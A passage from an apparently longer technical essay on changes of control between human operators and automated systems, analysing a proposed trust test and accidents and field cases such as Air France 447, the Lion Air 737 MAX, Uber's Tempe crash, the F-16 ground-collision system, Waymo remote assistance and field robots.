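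A fairly simple direct test would compare two versions of the arm on the table. Both would choose the right bottle in 80 of 100 reaches and hand back control equally often, but one would follow the transition table and the other would hand back control at random moments. Counting how often operators interrupt good and bad reaches would show whether they trust one version more or are better at judging when to trust it, as these invented figures illustrate.

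| Operator | Wrong reaches interrupted (of 20) | Right reaches interrupted (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| With the random version | 14 | 20 |
| With the predictable version, if she only trusts it more | 8 | 10 |
| With the predictable version, if her trust is better calibrated | 18 | 10 |

A questionnaire could produce the same higher score in the last two rows, even though she misses 12 wrong reaches in one and only 2 in the other.

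Even in this test, an operator who can foresee a handover may perform it better, so the predictable arm would complete more tasks although its own reliability hadn't changed. She might then trust it more because of those results rather than its predictability. The researchers would have to record how well each handover went and account for that in the analysis.

### Predictability and inattention

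Smooth, predictable automation may also give people less reason to pay attention. The drivers in the BMW simulator had heard that the system was flawless, and they performed much worse than manual drivers when they had to intervene. In the experiment by Kuehn and colleagues, even drivers whose only job was to monitor the automation reacted later than manual drivers. In the 2025 office-navigation study, operators knew less about the robot's surroundings when switching was automatic.

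But these experiments compare automation with manual driving, or one way of starting a switch of control with another. None compares predictable with unpredictable automation, so they can't show that predictability itself causes the problem. An erratic robot might keep its operator alert, or it might tire her and make her give up on it.

An operator can safely look away and do other work between handovers if each one comes with a tone and enough time to respond, and this is much of the reason for having a robot. But a rule that the robot always warns her first covers only the problems that the robot detects. After 200 punctual warnings she has probably stopped watching, and if a faulty sensor prevents the 201st, she has no other way of noticing that she needs to take over.

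The takeover experiments provide little evidence about how people respond when no warning comes, because the researchers excluded that case by design. Kuehn and colleagues assumed automation that recognised all of its limits and never gave a false alarm, and Gold and colleagues likewise used a system that reliably detected its boundaries. A driver who has learnt to rely on such a system's warnings may well respond later than 15 s, or not at all, when none comes.

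## What accidents and field use show about changes of control

Outside the simulator, warnings of a change of control sometimes come too late or not at all. When people die as a result, investigators reconstruct who had control and what the operators knew at each moment, often to a fraction of a second.

Such a reconstruction can prove that a particular sequence of events can lead to disaster, but it can't show how often this happens, because similar faults that end harmlessly rarely get the same scrutiny. It also can't show that clearer authority states would have prevented the crash, because nobody can repeat the flight with a different display.

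### Air France 447

The pilot of an Airbus A330 steers with a side-stick, and computers move the control surfaces in response, following a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), so the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Under alternate law, the same pull on the stick can cause a stall, which may be fatal, and the pilot has only a spoken warning to help prevent it.

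On 1 June 2009, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. Two co-pilots were in the cockpit while the captain rested.

| Time | Aircraft | Pilots |
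|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect; control law changes to alternate | Flying pilot: "I have the controls" |
| 2:10:16 | Displayed speeds are wrong | Other pilot: "we've lost the speeds", then names alternate law |
| 2:10:51 | Continuous stall warning starts | Flying pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose |
| 2:11:37 | Aircraft rolls to the left | Other pilot takes control, and the flying pilot takes it back |
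| About 2:11:45 | Stall warning stops, although the stall is getting worse | Captain has just returned |
| About 2:12:17 | Stall warning comes back soon afterwards | Flying pilot lowers the nose |
| 2:14:28 | Impact | |

The first transition went well by ordinary cockpit standards. The flying pilot claimed control at once, and his colleague soon named the loss of airspeed readings and the new control law. But the flying pilot may not have understood what the new law meant. The BEA considers it possible that he still believed the aircraft couldn't stall, which would have made the stall warning seem false.

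The screens also showed the fault's consequences but not its cause. The flight-control computers had a check designed to detect blocked probes, and it had worked. Yet the pilots saw messages about the autopilot, the thrust and the control law, and none about unreliable speed measurements. They never started the procedure for unreliable speed, which they had practised a few months earlier in a simulator where the fault produced no messages. This supports the five-state machine's rule that the stop lamp comes with the cause in words, at least where the software has identified the cause.

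### Guidance that returned by itself

The A330 also has a flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's display that show where to point the nose. When the speed measurements disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off and would return only if a pilot pressed a button. The bars vanished too, but they came back without a button press whenever enough speed measurements agreed again, which happened six times before the crash.

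Before the fault, the bars had guided the pilot to hold the cruising altitude. From 2:10:26 they guided him towards a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing by mistake, and from 2:10:42 towards 1,400 feet per minute. A line of text on the display showed the new target, but neither pilot read it out.

The BEA thinks the flying pilot may have followed the flight director bars, partly because guidance that disappears and then returns looks as though the computer has checked it. The bars indicated a slight nose-up movement when the stall warning started. The recorders captured the stick and the bars but not where the pilot was looking, so this remains a plausible inference.

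The flight director came back automatically, like robot assist in the faulty version of the five-state machine, where safety override returns the arm to that mode. The aircraft's case was worse because the guidance came back with a different goal. The BEA questions whether the flight director should return automatically at all.

The stall warning had a guard that was reasonable by itself but made the warning misleading in this accident. Below 60 knots, the computers treat the measured angle of attack as invalid and silence the warning, because too little air is flowing past the sensors and they might cause false alarms. The measured speed fell below that limit as the stall deepened, so the warning stopped while the pilot was wrongly keeping the nose up. When the pilot finally, and correctly, lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

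The two pilots also clashed over control. Either can take priority over the other's stick without consent, which Tessier and Dehais would class as competition. The pilot who said "controls to the left" held priority only briefly before his colleague took it back without a word, for reasons the BEA couldn't explain. About two minutes later, both moved their sticks at once before one told the other to take the controls. Pilots announce and confirm handovers out of habit, and that habit broke down under stress.

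The investigators also compared reports and statements from other crews in 17 events under similar conditions. Those crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable speed either, and many found the stall warning inconsistent with the rest of the situation. The disconnection alone therefore doesn't make a crash inevitable, but other crews misread it in similar ways.

### The 737 MAX

The crew of Lion Air flight 610 had no name for the software that was lowering their aircraft's nose. It was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX when a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack. On 29 October 2018 that sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*.

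The captain could interrupt MCAS and move the stabiliser back with the trim switches on his control column. About five seconds after he let go, MCAS acted again because the sensor still gave the same false reading. He countered it more than 20 times. He then passed control to the first officer, whose shorter presses on the switches were not enough to offset MCAS. The aircraft crashed into the sea off Java, killing all 189 people on board.

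Authority over the stabiliser had three states: the pilots moved it, MCAS moved it, or nothing electrical moved it. The trim switches, like a reclaim button, returned control from MCAS to the pilots, but MCAS still had permission to act again. Only a separate pair of cutout switches withdrew that permission, and they also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so the pilots had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The five-state machine prevents these repeated takeovers by cancelling the software's permission when the human reclaims control.

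The crew had little chance of working this out from their displays. According to the official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), quoted in Bellamy (2019), the bad sensor triggered warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and a light about the pressure in the system that gives the control column its feel. All were true, but none mentioned MCAS. The aircraft manuals and the pilots' training also left it out, which made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedure, according to the passage quoted in The Independent.

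The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, and that crew landed safely. A third pilot, travelling as a passenger on the flight deck, helped the crew resolve it, and they switched off the electric trim. AVweb notes that they didn't fully report the problem, so the next crew didn't know that the aircraft had moved its own stabiliser. We can't tell from two flights how much the third pilot contributed, but someone who isn't flying is well placed to notice that the trim wheel keeps turning by itself.

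Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond to such movements immediately and correctly. After a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* and found that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as assumed. As quoted in Aerospace America, the board concluded that several alerts at once can increase workload, and that this combination had not prompted the pilots to perform the right procedure immediately. It recommended that designers consider all the alerts a fault can set off, since a pilot who responds well to one alert may not respond well to several.

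Air101 (2019) quotes Dan Elwell of the US Federal Aviation Administration as saying that MCAS on the redesigned aircraft can operate only once unless the problem has been "completely resolved". This limit prevents repeated activation, much as cancelling permission would.

A lamp labelled "MCAS" might have saved Lion Air 610, but we can't tell from the accident. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that combined to cause it, including design, training and maintenance (FOX 13 Seattle, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, 2019). The Ethiopian accident is also a reason not to rely on knowledge alone. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond, and the crew did use the cutout switches. But at their high speed, the air pressed too hard on the stabiliser for them to move it back by hand. They turned the electric trim on again, and MCAS lowered the nose once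 more. Shutting out the software is of limited use if it also shuts off a motor that the person needs to do the job.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) compares the software's log with video of the employee.

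| Time before impact | Speed | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | Labels her "other", vehicle or bicycle in turn | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for 1 s, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 s later |
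| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it relabelled her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the adjacent lane, when she was walking steadily into the car's path. In a state machine, the equivalent fault would be an entry action that deletes the data needed to choose the next transition.

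Uber introduced the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because the software often detected hazards that didn't exist, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but she got no signal that the second had begun.

The software's definition of an emergency made her task harder. It treated a situation as an emergency only if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software therefore left the problem to her only when its own permitted braking was no longer enough. Even an alert at 1.2 s would probably have come too late, because drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.72 s on average to start responding.

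A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the delay, when the car was about 22 m from the point of impact, would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the software had to increase braking gradually, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The same calculation suggests that recognising her earlier would have made a larger difference. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 s before impact, the car was about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m, even if it braked gradually and never exceeded 7 m/s².

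The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. The other was that the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between brake commands if both systems sent one. A priority list like that of the five-state machine, or simply a rule to apply the harder braking command, would have solved the second problem but not the first.

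Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and braked at 1.4 s. In 17 variations the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo specified the system for pedestrians only up to 43 mph, while the car was travelling at about 43 to 44 mph.

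The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching. It also blamed Uber for having no adequate way to counter complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring automation that usually works. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

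A handover had succeeded on the same trip about 19 minutes before the crash, when the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging and the operator took control 3 s later. This shows that the operator responded to a change of control when the car announced it. It doesn't prove that an alert would have saved the victim, because an emergency leaves less time than an orderly disengagement.

Uber's software followed its defined modes and emergency sequence. A model checker could have confirmed that every action suppression ends after one second. But the specification relied on the operator to act during that second and gave her no sign that she was needed. Checking the software against the specification wouldn't have revealed this problem unless the model had included what she knew. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even if braking could only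 make a collision less severe. Uber also made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and left Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking enabled.

### An override that has saved pilots

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service in 2014, also takes control from the pilot only at the last moment. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and keeps calculating whether an escape manoeuvre would still clear the ground. When the margin is nearly gone, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

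The pilot can overrule the system at any time by holding a switch on the stick. The designers gave this high priority. Their rules, in order of priority, were that the system must do no harm, must not get in the pilot's way, and must prevent collisions. The system waits until the last moment to act because of the second rule, since fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

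By the early 2020s, the US Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had credited the system with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in a hard turn. An unconscious pilot can't agree to a change of control or answer a question, so neither Flip-Team's mutual agreement nor a clarification state would have helped those pilots.

The F-16 system and Uber's software both delayed acting to avoid false alarms. The F-16 system waits only as long as its own manoeuvre can still work and then performs it, which is the principle of runtime assurance. Uber's software began its delay when the braking it was permitted to use was already too weak to prevent the collision, and it relied on the operator for the rest.

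MCAS, like the F-16 system, moved the controls against the pilot's wishes. But an F-16 pilot knows the system exists, can feel it act, and can override it with a switch without disabling anything needed to fly. The F-16 system also responds to a danger that ends when the aircraft climbs, whereas MCAS responded to a false reading that no manoeuvre could correct.

But the count of pilots saved has its own bias, because it includes the flights on which the system worked and leaves out crashes it failed to prevent and unnecessary pull-ups. An F-16 pilot is also usually alone and over empty ground, so wrongly overruling the system mostly endangers the pilot, whereas at the robot arm's shared table it could endanger others.

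### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxis have no operator in the driver's seat, but people can help them remotely. Under remote assistance, a person gives advice while the car's software controls the steering and brakes. Under remote driving, the person controls the car directly. The two differ mainly in what happens when the connection fails. Under remote assistance the software can keep driving, but under remote driving the car is left without a driver and must stop by itself.

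Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, uses remote assistance. If a car can't determine whether a lane is closed, for example, it sends a question with live camera images to a remote worker, who can answer or propose a path. The car's software then decides whether to follow the proposal. In Shekhar and colleagues' terms, the person advises and the robot evaluates the advice, so the roles are reversed from the bridge example.

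This arrangement protects the car better against a bad answer than against a late one. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. So many cars asked at about the same time that answers came late, and some cars stopped and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

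Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 workers each need 15 s to answer a question, so together they handle 160 a minute. If 1,000 cars each send one question every ten minutes, 100 arrive per minute and the workers have time to spare. If a power cut makes each car send one every five minutes, 200 arrive per minute and the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait two and a half minutes.

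A timeout alone doesn't solve this problem because a car waiting in a junction, unlike the arm on the table, may block a fire engine. The car needs a fallback it can carry out without a reply, such as treating the junction as a four-way stop or pulling over before entering it. Testing one car at a time would not have exposed the fault, because each request was reasonable and the failure came from the number of cars sending requests at once.

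### Robots in the field

Field exercises with robot teams put a similar load on one person. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes an outdoor exercise that simulated prospecting on the Moon, with five robots and a single operator. The robots explored the site and took scientific measurements at points of interest.

Each robot could work at three levels. Under mission-level autonomy, the robots generated tasks, divided them among themselves and carried them out. Under task-level autonomy, the operator chose the tasks. Teleoperation overrode both, and operators generally use it to free a stuck robot or make fine corrections. The designers aimed to keep the robots at the highest level as long as possible.

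One robot failed completely during the mission, and the team still finished 82.3% of its tasks. Oberacker and colleagues report an autonomy ratio of 86% and describe the operator's workload as only 78.2%, but the operator had less spare capacity than "only" suggests. If the ratio means that each robot needed the operator for 14% of its working time, the five robots together needed 70% of one person's time. Seven would need 98%, even if no two needed help at the same moment. By this rough estimate, the operator was already close to the limit, and a fault that affected several robots at once could have overloaded them.

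The exercise shows that one person can supervise such a team and that the team can survive the loss of a member. It didn't include a different set of modes for comparison, so it can't show how much the three levels contributed.

If a robot loses its signal at a nuclear accident site, stopping is safe for people but can end the mission. In October 2011, operators lost contact with a Japanese robot called Quince inside a reactor building at Fukushima Daiichi when its communication cable failed. Quince stopped, which endangered nobody, but it stayed there because people couldn't safely go in to fetch it. A designer might add a state in which a robot that loses contact retraces its path to the last point where it had a signal, provided it can do so without a cable and without blocking the way for the next robot.

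### Humanoids with a remote operator

Remote takeover is now part of a household product. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely, seeing the home through its cameras.

Scheduling a session settles consent in advance, much like the permission setting in the five-state machine, and gives the remote worker time to prepare. This should avoid the sudden handovers that caused trouble in the aircraft and the test car. But 1X's description is a plan for how the service should work, and it contains little information about how often such sessions go wrong in real homes.

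The arrangement also adds a third party, so the owner, the remote worker and the robot's software can give conflicting commands. Of the two people, only the owner is in the room. If she shouts "stop" while the remote worker is using NEO to lift a pan off the stove, her command should outrank the worker's. The robot would then have to put the pan down safely before stopping, even if the connection to the remote worker failed halfway.
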